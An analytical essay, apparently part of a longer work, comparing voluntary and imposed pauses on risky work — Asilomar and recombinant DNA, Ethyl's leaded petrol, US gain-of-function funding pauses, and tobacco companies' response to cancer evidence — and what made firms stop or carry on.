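### Asilomar: containment matched to risk

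About 150 people, 90 of them American, met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, warned them that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

Agreement was not certain. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now thought everyone should proceed with their experiments. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Watson heckled, saying nobody could even measure the risks. The evening before the final session, lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if an engineered microbe hurt somebody, which made having no rules look less attractive.

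The meeting let most of the work resume under precautions that depended on the estimated danger. The levels below come from the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

| Risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating or smoking |
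| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; cabinets to contain spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; weakened bacteria |
| High | Genes that could make a microbe cause severe disease | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste |
| Too dangerous for now | DNA from the most dangerous germs; toxin genes; more than 10 litres of a culture that makes something harmful | None adequate |

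The weakened bacteria were the meeting's best idea, because a microbe that cannot survive outside the laboratory is much less of a threat if someone carries it out of a sealed room on their clothes. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, spent about a year building a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it would not find in the human gut.

Berg and his co-organisers called their risk levels interim, and they expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in. They also asked for annual reviews and for research into whether laboratory bacteria could survive in nature.

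### Federal guidelines and a city's own rules

In June 1976, NIH turned the Asilomar rules into stricter guidelines. A university that broke them could lose its NIH money. Fredrickson, then NIH's director, writes that half a decade of recriminations followed Asilomar, with bills in Congress and attempts to stop the research in court.

The best-known dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing the same month. In July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend the riskier work for three months, later extended to about seven, and appointed a board of residents who were not experts in the field. After questioning scientists on both sides, the board unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines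 and a few extra safeguards. The council wrote these terms into law in February.

Specialists in gut infections met in 1977 and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into one that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested the risk by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments required only ordinary laboratory precautions.

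The evidence was not the only reason NIH relaxed its rules. Scientists disliked the paperwork and worried about falling behind laboratories abroad, and NIH was regulating work that it also paid for. But the mouse experiments could have shown a hazard, and NIH ran them in a maximum-security laboratory for that reason.

### What companies did

The biologists of 1974 had no product to lose, but some were close to owning a valuable patent. Cohen described his and Boyer's gene-splicing method to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a month before *Science* published the letter that both men signed. Stanford applied for the patent that November, during the pause. Cobb writes that Berg learned of the application only weeks before Asilomar and was horrified. If the application had become widely known, the scientists' restraint would have looked like a way to get rich.

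Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, so Genentech could have ignored them. Cohen told critics that Stanford would require companies licensing the patent to follow the guidelines. But Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled how people used the technology, and Stanford's own licensing manager had written in 1974 that the main safeguard was scientists' restraint.

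That restraint weakened during the race to make insulin. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, where Boyer worked, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public did not hear about it until that autumn. The guidelines did bind these researchers, who were federally funded academics.

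The NIH guidelines influenced who won the insulin race but did not stop it. Genentech won in 1978 with a gene that its partners had built chemically, which let them avoid the strict containment NIH required for DNA taken from human cells. Their rivals at Harvard had to take their experiment to a British military laboratory.

Companies mostly followed the guidelines anyway. Eli Lilly, which was to manufacture Genentech's insulin, asked NIH for approval to grow engineered bacteria in large vats, and in 1980 NIH set up a formal scheme for companies that wanted such reviews. Companies probably complied because Congress might otherwise have passed a law, and because ignoring the rules would have left them in a weak position if someone fell ill. Cambridge's law covered private laboratories too, but it did not keep the industry away. Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1982.

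### Two verdicts on Asilomar

Defenders think the pause achieved a great deal and gave up little. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society calls a self-imposed halt to basic research "unprecedented, but it worked". The pause covered two types of experiment and lasted about seven months. Most of the work then went on under rules that scientists could loosen as they learned more. Human insulin made in bacteria was on sale by 1982.

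It is debatable whether the pause was only a small burden on scientists. Stanley Falkow, who studied plasmids, complained that virologists had dominated the planning and put the strictest prohibitions on people who worked with bacteria. Berg endured years of controversy. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes him avoiding the question of whether he regretted speaking out.

Critics object mainly to what the meeting left out. Baltimore told participants at the start that they would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. The organisers did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the research. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), says Asilomar dealt with "the means, not the ends". Leaving out weapons looks especially bad in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had just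 begun a large secret biological weapons programme and, according to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it.

Critics also argue that the scientists regulated themselves to prevent others from regulating them. Cobb thinks they accepted rules because they feared harsher federal regulation. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the meeting as a performance of responsibility, in which scientists announced their own restraint before anyone could impose it. But self-interest does not make the precautions worthless. Berg had dropped his experiment in 1971, when hardly anyone outside the field knew about it and no legislation was in sight.

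In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that this way of governing science wins public acquiescence in the short run but breeds "reactive distrust" later. The dispute in Cambridge supports part of the argument, since residents wanted a say in a decision that scientists had treated as their own. It also suggests that the scientists had less to fear from the public than they thought, because a group of laypeople spent months on the question and came to almost the same answer as the scientists had.

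The anniversary meeting, also at Asilomar, tried to correct these omissions. More than 300 people came, including activists, artists and members of Indigenous communities. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that 60 younger participants were chosen as "next-generation leaders". Participants discussed biological weapons, artificial intelligence and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The organisers published 27 separate "entreaties" rather than a single agreement, and each needed the support of only about a tenth of the participants.

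The narrow agenda of the 1975 meeting was a serious fault if the aim was to decide what genetic engineering should be for, but it also made a decision possible. Scientists who pause their work have to answer one question, whether to restart, and the 2025 meeting had no such question. Influenza researchers who paused some of their own work in 2012 also defined their pause narrowly.

### Leaded petrol and the deaths of 1924

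In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. This allowed more powerful engines. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that Thomas Midgley, who led the work and later helped invent CFCs, calculated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey created the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell it, and DuPont manufactured it.

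Lead was a well-known poison. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, the head of the US Public Health Service, asked whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the question had received serious consideration but that there was "no actual experimental data". The companies then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* reports that by August 1924 Ethyl had asked for and got the right to approve any article about the results before publication.

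That October, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. By Rosner and Markowitz's count, five of the 49 men in the unit died within days and 35 more fell ill. Kovarik counts seven deaths there and others at DuPont and General Motors plants. The true number is uncertain partly because the companies kept cases quiet. One refinery worker, Joseph Leslie, spent 40 years in a psychiatric hospital while most of his family believed he was dead.

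The Bureau of Mines published its reassuring findings the day after the fifth death. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol anyway.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference in Washington. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial lead, asked how anyone could control exposure across a whole country as they might in a factory.

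Ethyl had good reasons for suspending production and sales until scientists had settled the health question. Some of its largest markets were already closed, and an endorsement from independent scientists could reopen them. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, also later recalled that the directors were "very much afraid".

### A study of 252 men

The Surgeon General appointed a committee of six medical experts from leading universities. It examined 252 men in Ohio:

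| Group | Used leaded petrol | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 77 | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | 21 |
| Workers in factories with heavy lead dust | – | 61 |

The committee found some damaged red blood cells but no obvious lead poisoning among the men who handled leaded petrol or drove vehicles that ran on it. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled how the petrol was distributed and used. Sales resumed that year.

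The study could not have detected the harm that mattered most. Lead builds up in the body over many years, but the drivers had used leaded petrol for only about two years. They were also all adults, and lead does most damage to young children. Even in adults, the sample was too small to reliably detect rare poisoning. If leaded petrol had clearly poisoned one exposed man in a thousand, there would still have been an 87% chance of finding no cases among the 134 exposed men.

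The committee also badly underestimated how much lead would reach the streets. It relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik points out that this could happen only at first, because an engine cannot store lead indefinitely. Independent measurements in the 1960s showed far more lead in city air than the committee had estimated.

The committee's members knew that the study was weak. One of them, C.-E. A. Winslow, wanted the report to say that they had not had time for a more extensive study. The committee warned that wider use or longer exposure might reveal chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay the Public Health Service to continue the research. Winslow also recommended looking for a less poisonous additive. Ethyl's owners had told the 1925 conference that they had no practical alternative, but their own researchers had been studying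 alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916.

### Who did the research afterwards

Congress never paid for those studies. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, wrote in 1928 that they should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the supervision of the Public Health Service. He then dominated the field for about forty years from an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati.

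Kehoe argued that people had always had lead in their bodies and that it did no harm below a certain level. He set that level for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, the point at which a doctor could see symptoms. His method could not detect harm without obvious symptoms, such as a slight loss of intelligence in a child.

In 1958 Ethyl asked to put more lead in petrol. The Public Health Service agreed the next year, although its advisers regretted that nobody had done the studies the 1926 committee had asked for.

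The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no connection to the industry. He was using lead to work out the age of the Earth, and found so much of it everywhere that it kept ruining his samples. In 1965 he reported that the northern atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe had mistaken typical levels for natural ones. After publishing this, Patterson lost research funding, and members of his university's board with ties to the oil industry pressed for his dismissal.

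American regulators began to cut the lead in petrol in the 1970s, both to protect health and because lead ruins the catalytic converters that car makers were starting to fit to reduce smog. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37% as the amount of lead used in petrol roughly halved. Kovarik dates the end of leaded petrol in the United States to 1986, though it remained legal to sell small amounts for cars until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

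| | Recombinant DNA | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | Production and sale of the additive |
| Who had to comply | A small number of laboratories | One company |
| Who judged when to restart | Mostly scientists in the field | Outside medical experts |
| Time until they approved a restart | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Terms of the restart | Strict containment, to be revised | Sale under regulations, with a request for more research |
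| Who led the later research | NIH and university scientists | The seller's medical director |
| First major change to the rules | Within 3 years of the federal guidelines | After more than 40 years |

Ethyl's pause was better designed than the biologists' by the four conditions for a voluntary pause. It involved one company, which could hardly cheat without being noticed, and the people deciding whether to end it had less to gain from a restart than the biologists did. Those conditions help keep a pause in place, but they do little to ensure that the final decision is a good one or that a bad one is corrected later.

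The 1926 committee disbanded, and the Surgeon General had no budget to continue its work. The biologists left a standing committee at NIH with the money to run experiments and the power to change the rules. The burden of proof also differed. Ethyl could sell its additive until someone showed it was harmful, and it controlled most of the research that might have shown this. But a biologist who wanted looser rules needed evidence that the work was safe, so scientists had a reason to look for it.

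The recombinant DNA rules were never tested as hard, however. The evidence was reassuring, and NIH used it to relax rules that most scientists in the field already disliked. If the mice had developed tumours, NIH would have had to restrict its own grant holders just as companies were starting to invest in the technique.

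## Pauses imposed by a funder: gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, so NIH had to restrict some of its own grant holders. The scientists had not agreed to this pause. It was supposed to last less than a year but lasted more than three.

### A disputed term

Biologists use "gain of function" to mean a change that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The U.S. Government (2014) defined the term about as broadly in a list of questions and answers about the pause, and that definition would include the bacteria that Genentech altered to make insulin. The U.S. Government (2014) had described gain-of-function studies more narrowly when it announced the pause a month earlier, as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Most of the controversy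 is about a much smaller group of experiments that might produce a germ able to start a pandemic.

The definition a funder chooses determines whose work has to stop. If a rule names particular viruses, a researcher knows at once whether it applies, but a dangerous germ may be missing from the list. A rule about outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily, can apply to any germ, but researchers then have to predict a result that they are often running the experiment to find out.

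### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin announced that they had made forms of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December an advisory panel to the US government, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), asked two journals to leave out details that would help others repeat the work. The board approved revised versions of both papers in March 2012, and the journals published them within months.

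By then flu researchers had stopped such experiments themselves. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day pause so that governments and the public could discuss the risks, much as biologists had done before Asilomar. The pause lasted a year, and new American rules followed a month after it ended, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. The flu researchers had asked laboratories in the United States, and foreign laboratories using American money, to wait for those rules before restarting. NIH had helped pay for both disputed studies, so its conditions mattered to the laboratory in Rotterdam too.

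### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues had believed dead. It then disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of a harmless flu virus that was contaminated with H5N1. Also that summer, a scientist clearing a storeroom on NIH's campus found vials of smallpox from the 1950s. Nobody fell ill, and none of this was gain-of-function work, but the government cited the year's accidents as its reason for reassessing that research.

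On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped funding new projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the respiratory route. It had less control over work already under way. It required contractors to stop, but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

NIH first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists running them to judge whether the pause applied. According to the minutes of NSABB (2014), it then had to send all of them a clarification because the pause was not meant to cover some of the work. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reports that NIH let some MERS and flu studies resume that December.

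The pause eventually affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Francis Collins, NIH's director, thought the other 11 were probably obsolete by the time the pause ended in December 2017. The pause lasted until then because it could end only when officials adopted a new policy.

### From review to prohibition

| Date | What the US government did | Work covered |
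|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Stopped new funding | Certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses |
| December 2017 | Restored funding, with a special review | Work expected to enhance germs that could cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Announced a wider review | More germs and experiments, with more attention to animals and plants |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding and ordered a new policy | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin |
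| July 2026 | Prohibited funding for dangerous work and required outside review of doubtful cases | Seven kinds of outcome, for any biological agent |

Under the 2017 system, a scientific panel had to decide that a study's benefits justified its risks (McNeil, 2017, *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*). Applicants also had to show that no safer method would work equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, saw a loophole in this second requirement. He told STAT that some questions can be answered only by dangerous experiments, so the most dangerous studies could easily pass that test (*U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, 2017). The panel could still reject them if it decided that their benefits didn't justify their risks.

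The 2024 policy dropped the term "gain of function" as too vague and referred instead to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it.

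NIH then suspended dangerous gain-of-function work, and ended support entirely where the work was in countries of concern or had inadequate oversight, as the University of Maine told its researchers. It also required all grant holders to review their own projects. The suspensions covered 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, though a treatment-resistant strain would be much harder to control.

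Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy and took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct germ. It prohibits research only if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences", so which research is prohibited depends largely on how reviewers interpret that phrase. Lipsitch, quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive.

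Funding agencies were supposed to set up a single independent review body by mid-October 2026 and issue detailed guidance by mid-November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page of regulatory updates, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance. According to the page, research that NIH had already flagged was paused until NIH's own requirements were in place.

### How far the money reaches

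A funder can act quickly. The 2014 pause took effect the day it was announced, without a vote in Congress or a court case. But withholding money stops only people who cannot get it elsewhere, as was also the case with Boeing's supersonic airliner.

In 2014 the U.S. government could only encourage scientists with other sponsors to join the pause. It acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that it would need a new law to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations. In the meantime it relies on conditions attached to its funding. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for such research among all its projects, including those that a company or foundation pays for, and report what it finds each year. The government "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks and warns that failing to do so may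 affect their eligibility for funding later, but this gives little incentive to a private company that never expects to apply.

The policy also bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, including China. This ends American support for risky work there, but it also ends any influence that grant conditions gave the United States over how laboratories do that work.

The government relies on researchers to classify their own projects, even when it funds the work. Under the 2026 policy, they must state in writing whether a proposal might count as dangerous. A scientist who says yes faces extra paperwork and a review that may take 90 days. One who wrongly says no may lose the grant and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A nervous university may therefore report harmless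 work, while an overconfident scientist may fail to report something dangerous. The Chinese article reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

Little profit was at stake in any of these pauses, so they cannot show that a firm would give up a profitable product over similar evidence. They do show that a funder can stop work without the consent of the people doing it. A start-up that depends on one investor faces the same kind of pressure, but a firm funded by sales to thousands of customers faces much less of it.

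### Benefits and risks

Supporters of the research expect that knowing which changes make an animal virus more dangerous to people will help health officials watch for those changes in nature and let companies begin work on a vaccine before an outbreak. Lipsitch and other critics reply that officials seldom find a new virus early enough to use this knowledge, and that a change that makes one strain more dangerous may have little effect in another. They also think safer methods could answer many of the same questions.

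The medical argument is stronger for some projects than for others. Some of the exempted MERS research was meant to produce laboratory animals for testing treatments, a more immediate use than predicting how a virus might evolve. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology would rather invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Those investments would reduce the risk of accidents but do less to prevent misuse.

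A laboratory worker could become infected and carry an altered germ outside, or someone could deliberately release one. A hostile group might also use published research to make its own. A funding pause can prevent new results, but it can't stop people from using papers already published.

Covid-19 intensified the dispute without settling it. Some people believe the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reports that concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, helped bring about the 2024 policy.

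### Why safe years prove little

The harm critics fear most is very large but so rare that experience is a poor guide to it. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, used records of past laboratory infections to estimate the risk of creating highly transmissible flu viruses. They put the chance of starting a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that a laboratory did this work. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times Fouchier's figure.

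A long record without a disaster would not show who was right. If ten laboratories did this research for 20 years, they would accumulate 200 laboratory-years. Even if each laboratory had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, there would be an 82% chance that none did. Being 95% confident that the annual risk per laboratory was below 0.1% would require about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic, and being equally confident that it was below 0.01% would require about 30,000.

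A risk too small to notice could still be unacceptable. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, a laboratory with a 0.1% annual chance of causing one would cause an average of 10,000 deaths a year. At 0.01%, the average would be 1,000. The benefits are also hard to measure, because the research would be most valuable in a pandemic, and nobody could observe how many people would have died without it.

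Researchers can study some of the risk more directly. A laboratory can start a pandemic only if a germ escapes and then spreads widely. Ordinary accidents are evidence of how often germs escape, so the lapses of 2014 were relevant even though they involved other work. But the records are poor. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that assessed the risks during the pause, had too little data on human error to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones.

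No ethical experiment could test how far an altered germ would spread among people, so this is even harder to establish. NIH was able to test one of the feared hazards of recombinant DNA on mice. Without a comparable test, the decision whether to allow the research depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Under the 2026 policy, scientists with a doubtful project must satisfy reviewers that it will not produce a dangerous germ. If critics had to prove the danger instead, the research could continue for decades before they had enough evidence, and a firm with a product to protect could cite every safe year in its favour.

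## What separates firms that stopped from firms that carried on

By the end of 1953, American cigarette makers had better evidence that their product was harmful than Grünenthal had when it withdrew thalidomide. They kept selling cigarettes, and for more than forty years they defended them by saying that nobody had proved them dangerous. The strength of the evidence they had makes them the most useful comparison with the firms that stopped.

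### What the cigarette makers knew

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in a paper as early as 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Much stronger studies appeared in 1950. In one, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 British men who had lung cancer with 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only two of the cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. In late 1953 American researchers reported that 44% of the mice whose backs they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer. Tobacco companies now faced a statistical association in people and an animal experiment that helped explain it.

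Tobacco companies' own scientists took the research on smoking and lung cancer seriously. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured North America to meet leading researchers, including some who worked for the industry. All but one of those researchers believed that smoking caused lung cancer.

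Tobacco executives may have been slower to believe that smoking was harmful. An industry lawyer recalled that in 1953 many industry officials expected the claims to prove false. Such doubt was plausible then, but much less so after 1964. That year, after reviewing more than 7,000 articles, a committee advising the Surgeon General reported that smokers' death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers', according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*.

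### A pledge, and research to match

On 4 January 1954 the main cigarette manufacturers ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. In the statement, which *Jan. 4, 1954* reproduces, they called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity".

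That year a vice-president of Philip Morris, George Weissman, said that if the company knew it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another vice-president repeated the promise in 1972. The company would judge for itself whether the evidence was good enough, as DuPont would under its 1975 promise about CFCs. DuPont eventually acted on its promise, but in February 2000 Philip Morris was still telling the American financial regulator that the company's website did not admit that cigarettes cause illness.

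The research programme came from a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, whose founder had given up smoking for his health. According to Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the firm advised the companies to take control of the science, and rejected both personal attacks on researchers and simple assurances of safety. It then began looking for scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer or had another theory of what did.

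The tobacco companies' new research committee largely avoided the question it was supposed to answer, so it could spend millions of dollars with little danger of finding anything that would hurt sales. Its scientific director testified in 1960 that it had not studied tobacco smoke, and he refused to fund animal experiments. Ethyl's medical director had at least studied lead. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists the tobacco committee funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

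According to the European Environment Agency, the industry used the same approach from the 1970s to dispute the risks of second-hand smoke. It also offered governments voluntary codes on marketing and labelling. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew these codes were ineffective and used them to prevent binding rules. Brandt (2012) writes in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that several other industries later copied the strategy of manufacturing scientific uncertainty.

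### Why no manufacturer left

In 1954 cigarette companies sold little besides tobacco, so stopping would have meant closing. A company that closed would also have done little for public health, because its addicted customers could have bought another brand the same day.

The companies could sell filtered cigarettes to worried smokers. In 1953 one research director said how wonderful it would be to produce the first "cancer-free cigarette", and talked about what it would do to the competition. Filtered and low-tar brands took over much of the market, but they were not a safer substitute, because smokers inhaled the milder smoke more deeply.

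Philip Morris later bought a brewer and two large food companies, but cigarettes still earned most of its profit, and it kept making them. The pharmacy chain CVS had far less to lose. When it stopped selling cigarettes in 2014, it gave up about $2 billion a year, or less than 2% of its sales. CVS was trying to win business as a health care company, and selling cigarettes made that harder. No new finding prompted the decision, and its customers could still buy cigarettes elsewhere.

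### What finally changed the companies' conduct

Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid none of them damages. Juries tended to think that smokers had chosen the risk. That argument was weaker against the states, which began suing in 1994 to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Leaked papers and court orders then made the companies' internal records public. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the others when it began settling with states in 1996 and admitted the next year that smoking causes cancer.

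In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. The settlement also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the one founded in 1954, and a 2006 court ruling barred American companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*.

None of this ended cigarette sales. The leading companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack within days of the settlement, so smokers bore much of the cost. States also passed laws requiring companies outside the settlement to set money aside, which limited how far those companies could undercut the ones inside it. Liability changed what the companies said and how they advertised, but they could afford it and stay in business. Smoking among American adults has fallen from about 42% in 1965 to about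 11%, though no major manufacturer has given up cigarettes. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023) reports that tobacco still causes more than 8 million deaths a year worldwide.

### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the supersonic airliner, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, because in those cases no firm gave up existing sales.

| Case | Harm | Traceable victims | Substitute | Share of firm's revenue | Rule in force or near | Liability | Rivals ready to supply | Outcome |
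|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, Grünenthal, 1961 | Observed | Yes | None known | Almost half | Ban threatened | Possible | Yes, other sedatives | Withdrew it |
| CFC sprays, Johnson Wax, 1975 | Predicted | No | Yes, cheaper | None lost | State rules only | None | Yes | Stopped |
| Bendectin, Merrell, 1983 | None shown | No, but families sued | None known | Under 1% of its parent's | No | Heavy | In Canada | Stopped |
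| CFCs, DuPont, 1988 | Predicted; ozone loss measured | No | In development | About 2% | Treaty | Remote | Yes, but treaty limited them | Phased out |
| PFOS, 3M, 2000 | Predicted | No | Soon afterwards | About 2% | Threatened | Low at the time | Yes | Phased out |
| Vioxx, Merck, 2004 | Observed | Partly | Similar drug, sold abroad | 11% | No | Heavy | Yes, other painkillers | Withdrew it |
| Cigarettes, CVS, 2014 | Observed | Yes | None | Under 2% | No ban near | None | Yes | Stopped |
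| Leaded petrol, Ethyl, 1926 | Observed in workers | Workers only | Alcohol possible | Nearly all | Light | Low | Few | Resumed sales |
| Asbestos, Manville, 1930s on | Observed | Yes, but many suppliers | For some uses | Large | Not until 1972 | Decades away | Yes | Carried on |
| Cigarettes, manufacturers, 1954 on | Observed | Yes | Filters, no safer | Nearly all | No | Weak until 1990s | Yes | Carried on |
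| PFOA, DuPont, 1984 | Predicted | Not then | For one process | A few percent at most | No | Unlikely | Yes | Carried on |

Evidence alone is not enough to make a firm stop. The cigarette makers had strong evidence and carried on, and Ethyl resumed selling leaded petrol after workers had died making the additive. A firm can also stop without good evidence, as Merrell did when it gave up Bendectin over harm the drug did not cause.

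One reason safety evidence fails to stop a firm is that its managers have to interpret it. Le Menestrel and Rode's *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* cites research showing that people tend to read an ambiguous situation in their own favour, often without noticing. It also quotes a former president of Manville, who said of the company's mistake over asbestos that "the blunder was denial". Managers who fool themselves this way can carry on without lying, and more evidence of the same kind may not change their minds.

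Regulation is not always needed to make a firm stop. Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order from the FDA, although the FDA might soon have acted on the trial results. CVS is a clearer example, because it stopped selling cigarettes when it faced no prospect of a ban.

When several firms can make a product, ending it takes a government rule. Merck could end Vioxx by itself because it held the patent, but no single producer could end CFCs. Governments had to act to end both CFCs and leaded petrol.

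*A firm that stops willingly has a substitute or gives up only a small share of its revenue.* This claim holds up best, although Vioxx fits it poorly. Merck sold a related painkiller abroad but not in the United States, and Vioxx brought in 11% of its revenue, which is small only by a generous standard. Thalidomide is a clearer exception, unless the threat of a ban means that Grünenthal did not stop willingly. That is a fair reading, but if every costly exit counts as unwilling, no case could refute the claim. Ethyl also suspended sales of its only important product in 1925, though it meant only to pause.

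Even if having little to lose makes a firm more likely to stop, it is not enough. PFOA was a small part of DuPont's business, yet the company kept using it for 29 years after its 1984 meeting about the chemical. In 1988 it promised to give up CFCs. The evidence about CFCs was public and a treaty already limited them, while few people outside DuPont knew about the PFOA in the water.

The two columns on harm and victims are less informative than one might expect about which firms stopped. DuPont gave up CFCs when there were no identifiable victims, and the cigarette makers kept selling even though their own scientists could explain their customers' illnesses.

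### Why the table gives no frequencies

Seven of the eleven firms in the table stopped, but this is not evidence of how often firms stop. These are famous cases, and people remember them because the harm was great or the decision was surprising.

With so few cases, patterns also appear by chance. Revenue share matches the outcome in nine of the eleven, if 11% counts as small. But if someone filled in all seven columns of possible causes by tossing a coin for each cell, there would be a 38% chance that at least one column matched the outcome, or its exact opposite, in nine or more cases. The claim about revenue therefore rests more on the reasons to expect it, such as a firm's need to survive, than on the count.

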